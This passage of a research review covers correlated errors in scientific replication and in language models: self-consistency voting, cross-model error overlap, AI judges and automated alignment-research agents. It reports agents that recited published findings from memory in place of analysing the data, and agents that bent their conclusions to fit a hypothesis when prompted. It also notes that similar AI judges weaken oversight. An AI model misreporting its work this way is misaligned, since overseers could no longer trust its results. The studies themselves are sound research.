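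That benefit may not come from the additional papers. Danchev and colleagues found that when a claim later gained strong support, the first paper to make it already matched L1000 72 per cent of the time. So the claims that went on to attract several papers were more likely to match it from the start. The researchers suggest that many of the other claims were chance findings, and that laboratories that failed to confirm them did not publish their results.

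The papers agreed with one another far more than with L1000. Of the pairs of papers on the same claim, 98.9 per cent agreed on the direction of the effect if they shared an author, and 88.9 per cent if they did not. Shared error would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if a laboratory used the same cells and doses each time.

Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims that had support from at least two papers and a consistent result in L1000. They scored each claim on how little its papers overlapped. For two papers, author overlap is the number of shared authors divided by the number of distinct authors. If each paper has five authors and they share two, the overlap is 2/8 and the independence score is 0.75. They calculated similar scores for experimental methods and for the earlier work the papers cited.

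All three kinds of independence predicted a match. The odds of a match were about 6.3 times as high for claims at the top of the scale for author independence as for those at the bottom. The ratio was also 6.3 for methods, and it was 5.5 for cited work. When a few people dominated the papers on a widely supported claim, it was about as likely to match as a claim from a single paper.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of a change of method. Independent teams also tend to use different methods and cite different work, so the three scores are correlated. When the researchers put all the factors into one model, the amount of support and the dominance of a few authors accounted for most of the effect.

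### Did independence cause the difference?

In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman offered another explanation. Outside laboratories may be more interested in repeating results that hold in many settings. Such results would attract independent teams and also match the L1000 data, even if the teams' independence had no effect. If so, asking more teams to work separately would not make their findings more reliable.

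Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know in advance which claims were right, and thought it more likely that the original laboratories chose not to publish contrary results. Danchev added that if the claims of close-knit groups held in fewer settings, their papers should conflict, but their papers almost always agreed. Danchev accepted, however, that the study had shown an association but not a cause.

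Danchev's argument is not conclusive. A group that always uses the same type of cell will get consistent results even if the effect is different in other cells. Restricting the analysis to effects that were consistent across L1000's conditions makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Gelman's explanation also fits the finding that claims with strong eventual support were better from their first paper onwards. The two explanations are compatible, and the study does not show how much each contributes. A funding body could measure this with an experiment, by choosing claims at random and paying outside teams to test some of them and the original teams to test the rest.

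In 2022 two members of the team, working with a new colleague, published a similar analysis of claims that one gene increases or decreases the activity of another. They used two programs to extract the claims from the abstracts of papers, and again used L1000 to check them. They then trained a statistical model to predict which claims had the direction right. Given one correct claim and one incorrect claim, the model scored the correct one higher about three times in four.

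Claims were more often wrong when most of the support came from one research community, or from papers that shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal and the university made no difference, although claims from prominent journals had done better in the earlier study. Claims were more often right when many claims had been published about closely connected genes, so more work on the same topic seemed to help. The model also inferred the direction of an effect more accurately when more communities had studied it, though four or more communities had studied only about 37 of the effects in that test.

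The researchers also simulated spreading papers more evenly over the possible effects, and this too made the model more accurate. They noted that in practice, a popular claim is more likely to get its hundredth replication than an unpopular one is to get its second.

The second analysis is not an independent replication of the first, because they share authors and both use L1000 as the ground truth. If the cells in L1000 respond differently from those that small specialist communities study, both analyses would have counted correct claims from those communities as errors.

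## How often language models make the same mistakes

The easiest way to get a second opinion from a language model is to run it again, but the two runs have even more in common than a study and its repetition by the same team. Random sampling may change the answer, but the chance of error on a given question stays the same because it depends on the weights and the prompt.

### Asking one model many times

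Suppose 80 per cent of the questions in a test are easy for a model, and each sample (one complete answer) is right 90 per cent of the time on these. On the other 20 per cent, each sample is right only 30 per cent of the time, and the wrong samples for a given question all give the same answer. Across the whole test, a sample is right 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3).

The table compares two ways of using more samples. One takes the majority answer. The other puts every sample through a perfect outside check, such as a proof checker, and succeeds if at least one sample is right.

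| Samples | Majority is right | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 96.6% |
| 11 | 81.5% | 99.6% |
| 101 | 80.0% | almost 100% |

Voting helps a little at first by correcting occasional mistakes on the easy questions. As the number of samples grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones, so its accuracy falls back to 80 per cent. Using an outside check on the same samples improves accuracy far more than voting does. Ten samples all miss a hard question only 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), so ten samples with a perfect check solve 99.4 per cent of the whole test. Repeated sampling can therefore be a good way to find correct answers even when agreement among the samples is a poor test of whether an answer is correct.

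The errors of any two samples in this example have a correlation of 0.34 because some questions are harder than others. The errors of separately written programs are correlated for the same reason.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether real samples behave like this. They took batches of a model's answers to the same question, selected those in which the most common answer was wrong, and measured how strongly the answers in each batch agreed. They then used other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer to that question, and simulated independent draws at those rates. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement for five open-weight models (versions of Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4).

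For OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, a fixed leaning on each question reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions, and 59 to 78 per cent on mathematics problems with open answers. The GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who had each written their own prompts, and differences between batches could account for the rest. A fixed leaning is a good first description of how one model errs, though the analysis cannot identify where the leaning comes from.

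### When a model agrees with itself

In the worked example, an answer shared by at least eight of ten samples is wrong only 9 per cent of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much higher figure for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Fifty-three people on a graduate course drew 50 samples for each question assigned to them. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of the GPQA Diamond cases, and the agreed answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The majority answer was wrong 52 per cent of the time overall, so answers with strong agreement were only slightly more likely to be right.

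The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed with each other less often, and when they did agree, that was a better sign that they were correct. With step-by-step prompting, 28 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

Many of the errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every person who tried it. However, some of this consistency came from repeating the same option letter rather than the same answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56 per cent of them.

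Ding then drew ten samples per question from three newer Claude models. High-agreement answers were wrong 43 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent but not the most accurate. These percentages are rough because there were only 48 questions.

Two other studies also found models that repeat their errors. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that refine a whole answer in stages instead of writing it piece by piece. Greater agreement between runs went with greater accuracy, but in 78 cases, 13 per cent of all the errors, the models settled firmly on a wrong answer. In 77 of these, all 20 runs gave that answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of labelling legal documents, the systems JEV and Astra each repeated their labels on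 28 of 30 items, but five of JEV's repeated labels and six of Astra's were wrong. Sonnet repeated its labels on only 25 items, and one of those labels was wrong.

### Wrong answers from different models

Using different models helps to some extent. In one comparison on multiple-choice questions, Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the effective-votes formula, three samples of one model count as about 1.2 votes, and answers from three different models count as about 1.6. Groups of three answers from different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than groups of three from one model. On mathematics problems, the gain was two points, which could have been due to chance.

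Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of errors across models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, by chance | Same wrong option, observed |
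|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicted that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer 74 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

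These models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from 2024 and some earlier ones, are now old. The chance rates also assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Good test questions include at least one wrong option that looks right, and two students who had never met would often both choose it. The models' wrong answers do coincide more often than chance predicts, but some of the excess may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

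The percentages also don't measure how often two models are both wrong, because they leave out every question that either model got right. Counting all questions in the same data, Gorbett and colleagues report that a pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2 per cent of the Helm questions and 17.7 per cent of the Hugging Face ones.

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues graded models using a strong model's answers as the key. This method marked a wrong answer as right whenever the strong model had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of models better than the strong one, because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

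Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a metric that adjusts for their accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. They found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels also helped less when the two were similar, since the strong model can learn less from a model that makes similar errors.

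Newer models seem to be more alike, at least in their judgements. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) reports an agreement score of 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. Two human readers scored about 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, agreed with each other twice as closely as the older GPT-4o agreed with itself when asked again. These scores measure agreement rather than error, so they cannot show whether the newer models share more mistakes.

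### Nine judges and 67 models

The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth about two votes came from seven developers and all date from 2024 or 2025. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

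Nine language models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 91 per cent of the time, whereas an answer shared by nine independent judges would almost certainly have been right.

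To test whether hard items explained the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that had divided people to a similar degree. The correlation fell to 0.06, so items that people find hard account for little of it, though models may find other items hard. The corresponding effective number of votes for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. This comparison probably favors people somewhat, because the key was made from their own answers and because careless slips, which are independent, raise the effective number of votes without making anyone more accurate.

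Chen's survey is more recent and much larger, with 67 models from 21 providers. They range from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in June 2026. Chen counted the questions that every model tested got wrong. The programming test used 18 of the models, and the multiple-choice science test used 52, without the newest reasoning models.

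| Task | Questions | Every model wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics, open answers | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% |
| Science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

The counts are small, and the true rate in the first row could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. Even so, the observed rate is more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted by a statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all pairs. Pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure, and here the estimate based on them was too low.

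The same data look better for search than for voting. The best model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems in the first row, while 94.8 per cent were solved by at least one of the 67 models. A perfect outside check could recover that 11-point difference. Without one, a system would have to pick, for each problem, a model that had solved it. Chen trained several programs to choose a model for each question in a smaller mixed test, and they did little or no better than always using the best model.

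### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts have an advantage over test questions because events provide the answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a Claude Sonnet model for the probability of a yes on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation stayed about the same when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes seemed to have been in the models' training data.

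Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from work published in 2014. The comparison is weak because the human figures come from different questions. The method can also produce a high correlation by itself, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters could pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the outcomes were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. They would share no mistaken belief, but both would be far too low whenever the answer was yes and far too high whenever it was no.

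All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of shared error. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Correlated forecasters can still do well together if each is good enough. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment had only 31 questions, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

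More recent models give similar forecasts, with exceptions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 to find the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions. Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

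On its own, Grok was only the third most accurate forecaster, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, so the exact gains may not carry over to new questions.

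### Choosing a checker from another family

A common precaution is to have a model from one family check a model from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, from GPT-J, released in 2021, to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims were true. To compare families, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers.

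Across all pairs, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with the first probe but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the second.

Two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse, so the next table leaves them out. It splits false agreement into the overlap expected by chance and the part that correlation adds.

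| | First probe, same family | First probe, different families | Second probe, same family | Second probe, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and changing families removes only a small part of that half. The one-point improvement with the first probe was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared models of similar size, but individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Anyone choosing a checker would therefore learn more by testing the specific pair on claims with known answers than by looking up who made the models. This has not yet been tested for written answers from the strongest current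 models.

### The same question or the same answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, which matters when the models' answers are put to a vote. Suppose three of nine models answer a four-option question correctly. If the other six all choose the same wrong option, it wins by six votes to three. If they split evenly among the three wrong options, each gets two votes and the right answer wins. The user can also see from the scattered answers that something is wrong.

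In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. All nine were right on 290 items, so they gave the same answer on 319 items in total.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and some older ones such as Llama 3.3. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on all but five of the questions (98.4 per cent). A majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent, because on many of the harder questions more models chose a particular wrong answer than the right one.

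### Faulty keys and faulty marking

Some apparent errors come from flaws in the test. Of the five questions that every model got wrong in the Colombian test, one depended on a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. Only one model was marked correct on another question, which had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models, all four answered D to a question whose key was B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

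Faulty answer keys could make better models appear to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 per cent of questions, and every model is marked wrong on those. Two models that independently make real mistakes on 20 per cent of the other questions will have a measured error correlation of 0.07. If that rate falls to 2 per cent for both models, the correlation rises to 0.49, and 98 per cent of the questions on which both are marked wrong have a faulty key. Faulty keys may therefore partly explain the finding that accurate models have more similar errors, especially on tests where the best models score close to full marks.

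Faulty labels cannot explain all of the correlation between models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' written verdicts on a set of simple, carefully checked statements, where faulty labels are rare. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.24, on a dataset with less reliable labels.

Marking can also go wrong. Chen first used a program that misread long-winded answers and misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, then marked everything again with a better program. When all 67 models get a question wrong, a person should check the answer key first.

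### From multiple choice to open questions

Research questions seldom come with four answers to choose from, and the format makes a large difference. The last two rows of Chen's table use questions from the same science test, with and without the options. On the questions and models common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent without the options, and the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7 per cent.

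Guessing explains part of the change. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that all of them would miss the right one is about one in three million. So when many models take a multiple-choice test, at least one may get a question right even if none of them can answer it without guessing. The free-response figure may be wrong in the other direction, because a panel of five language models marked those answers and could have made the same mistakes as each other.

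Wrong answers can also vary more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Ding's other test, AIME, is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right in only 17 per cent of cases on AIME, but an average of only 46 per cent of its samples agreed on that answer, compared with 89 per cent on GPQA. A user who saw such varied answers would have good reason to distrust them. Joint failure may therefore be more common on open questions than multiple-choice tests suggest, while confident agreement on one wrong answer may be less common.

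That second, more hopeful point applies less to reviewing. A model that checks a proof or a paper usually has to decide whether it is sound. There are only two possible answers, so two reviewers who both get it wrong necessarily agree.

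## What copies of one model do with the same research problem

Copies of a model have much more room to differ on a research problem than on a test question. They can start from different ideas or analyse the same data in different ways. In 2026, several groups gave many copies the same problem and recorded what each one did.

### Nine copies on one training problem

Anthropic published one of these experiments in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The copies had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model's task was to judge which of two chat replies people had preferred.

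The score measured how far a method raised the strong model's accuracy from the weak teacher's level (0) towards the level it would reach if trained on correct labels (1). If those levels are 60 and 80 per cent, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about 18,000 dollars.

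Each agent had its own workspace, could submit results for scoring any number of times, and posted its findings on a shared forum. The agents in this team began with different, deliberately vague directions, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining how a model works internally) or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its members quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

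To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of agents working in family k. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents are in one family and 3.2 bits if they are in nine different ones. With six agents in one family and the other three in a family each, it is 1.4 bits. The team with directions kept its variety, while the other team's entropy soon collapsed as its agents crowded into self-training and a few other families.

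This comparison used one team of each kind. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling the agents within a team, but those agents read each other's findings, so one early success could have drawn all of them in the same direction. A second team without directions might have behaved differently.

The forum also makes it hard to tell whether the agents converged because they had the same weights or because they followed each other. Development runs suggest that the weights played a part. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, self-training was over-represented in that pool too, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

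All the agents tuned their methods on the same two small models and the same chat data, so a method that exploited some peculiarity of these would have looked good to all of them. The best method carried over to other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of getting judgements from the larger model was too crude, and a single attempt cannot show whether the idea carries over.

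### Different starting points with more teams

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested starting directions with many more teams in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each team had five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, which shared a literature review, a forum and a leaderboard. The teams looked for ways to train ten faults out of small models. The faults included sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

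The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. They started 30 runs from these ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets of runs reached similar scores. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven faults that people had proposed ideas for. This comparison favors the agents, since the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent score was the best of about 150 attempts.

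A smaller experiment on jailbreaks bears more directly on variety. Seven teams of five agents were given no human idea, seven were given one idea to share, and seven were given a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured the entropy of the family mix over successive groups of eleven methods. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference was gone within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to the same family. Their scores were also similar, with the teams given no idea slightly ahead.

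The two experiments do not flatly contradict each other, because they differed in both problem and instructions. The April agents had vague directions, while the August agents had specific ideas that they were allowed to drop after a fair trial. But seven teams of each kind are better evidence than one, and they suggest that different starting points do not keep copies' approaches different for long when the copies share their results.

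Convergence can be a response to evidence. On two of the ten faults, the agents switched to a second training method once it did better than the first. Across the ten faults, the breadth of a team's search did not predict its score. Sharing results may have helped. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 per cent without it, although repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

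The agents relied heavily on a few published methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. The most common method differed between faults, and Anthropic describes the agents as converging on what the research literature favours. People who read the same literature may converge in the same way. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centred on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

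The agents could propose different methods when required to. In one test, an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not rate as surprising enough. The judged novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores for the human ideas. Both new methods scored at least as well as the old ones on the tests the agents were optimising. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. So the ordinary team seems to have left a better method for power seeking untried.

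### Ideas from separate sessions

Separate runs show more clearly what copies have in common. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes more than 20 agent runs on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but all the methods combined a small trainable add-on with a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks.

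Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas on a much larger scale. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine AI models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Evenness in the table is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it would be 1 if all seven kinds were equally common.

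| | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness of motivations | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Evenness of methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

One model predictably has a narrower range than the many researchers behind thousands of papers. It is more telling that all nine models lean towards connecting separate lines of work. Even the model least inclined to do this did so in 47 per cent of its ideas, so no mixture of the nine could bring the figure below that. Extended reasoning increased the imbalance in both models on which the researchers tested it. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

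The task may have encouraged this, because the prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which invites an idea that joins them. However, other wordings produced the same preference. The researchers also chose the earlier works by looking at what the human authors went on to do.

Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different companies, were also closer to each other (similarity score 0.83) than either was to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) notes that such scores are sensitive to wording. In its data, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and a companion app.

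Deng and colleagues offer two reasons why a model produces similar ideas. Every session draws on the same pooled knowledge, whereas each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows. Early ideas in a session also constrain later ones. In experiments on ideas for fitness products, asking each session to answer as a different ordinary person reduced the first problem but made the second worse. Asking the model to draft short titles and revise them to be more distinct reduced the second. Together, the two instructions produced more varied ideas than people did. It is unclear whether they would work for research ideas, which need specialist knowledge.

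Real differences in the input may have a similar effect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave a Claude Haiku model the biographies and publication titles of 24 researchers and asked for one research direction for each. The directions formed 22 distinct groups, with two pairs of repeats, both about uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. The test counted only near-duplicates, so it would have missed a shared template like the one in the continual-learning runs.

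Copies can also diverge because of their separate histories. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on the same programming problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and their solutions fell into five clusters of similar approaches. Each copy mostly stayed near the cluster it had reached early on, much as the agents on Hong and Page's ring stop at different local optima.

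In this case, fresh copies with the same weights could often get an agent unstuck. Periodically, the researchers started four new copies that had the agent's files but not its conversation, let them work for a while and continued with the best one. The table gives average scores over 11 tasks, scaled to make the tasks comparable. Every method had the same budget.

| | Keeping the conversation | Clearing the conversation |
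|---|---|---|
| One copy throughout | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Several copies at intervals, keeping the best | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation helped even without extra copies, so the agent's record of its earlier reasoning was part of what had held it back. The larger gain from several copies depended on an automatic score that could identify the best one.

On some tasks, more varied ideas are associated with higher scores. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which agents look for signals that predict share prices. Runs with less similar ideas in each round tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score over 28 runs). But the test rejects signals that are too closely correlated with those an agent already has, so it rewards variety by design.

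### Human analysts as a baseline

After choosing an idea, researchers must decide how to analyse the data. Many-analyst studies give the same data and question to many independent teams to measure how much these decisions vary. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported the results of 73 teams that had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

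In 2024 Albert Menkveld and colleagues published a similar study of 164 finance teams that tested six hypotheses about a market. The estimates varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. The project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

Teams can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because many choices, such as which countries to include or how to measure immigration, have more than one defensible answer. In the immigration study, however, the choices that Breznau and colleagues could identify left most of the variation in the estimates unexplained. The studies are a useful baseline for AI systems because they show how much independent people differ, although they do not show which teams were right.

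### Forty runs on immigration and social policy

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Breznau's question and data to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running on Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5). Each agent did the whole study 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original 73.

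| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Estimates compatible with no effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Typical similarity of two models | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Teams or runs that used all available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The similarity score covers 174 possible choices. It is the number of choices that two statistical models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

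Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. The claim about Claude Code is well supported, at least in the number of models. It fitted three times as many as the human teams did, and its models were no more alike than theirs. Codex fitted about as many models as the human teams, but its models were considerably more alike.

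The two agents resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex), although they come from rival companies. Both seemed to choose from a narrower set of countries, but 25 per cent of 20 teams is only five teams and 5 per cent is one run, so chance could explain those differences. However, Claude Code's usual main analysis included the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow as separate factors in one model, which none of the 342 human models did.

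The agents' estimates and conclusions were mostly close to those of the human teams. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. When the researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code found support in 18 runs and Codex in 5.

Claude Code's estimates had hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19 to 26 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. But the agent changed how it drew conclusions from its estimates. In 10 of the 20 neutral runs, its conclusion referred to a rule it had set in advance for what would count as support. With the new instruction, this happened in only 2 runs. Telling the agents only that they believed in the hypothesis had a much weaker effect, with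 5 supporting runs for Claude Code and 4 for Codex.

A shared instruction can correlate the conclusions of many runs while leaving their methods diverse. Here, one sentence in the prompt produced most of the 18 supportive conclusions out of 20. Because the runs used varied methods, those conclusions would look like strong corroboration to someone who saw only the reports.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports the same sensitivity in nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid, but the results of the rest still varied widely. The share of supportive conclusions was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt encouraged a search for supporting results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. The difference was much smaller between prompts that only called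 the hypothesis plausible and prompts that only called it implausible.

One of the datasets came from a well-known study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. In early trials, some agents reported the published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Copies of a model can all recall the same findings, so several could appear to replicate a famous result when none had tested it.

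### A hundred and fifty agents on market data

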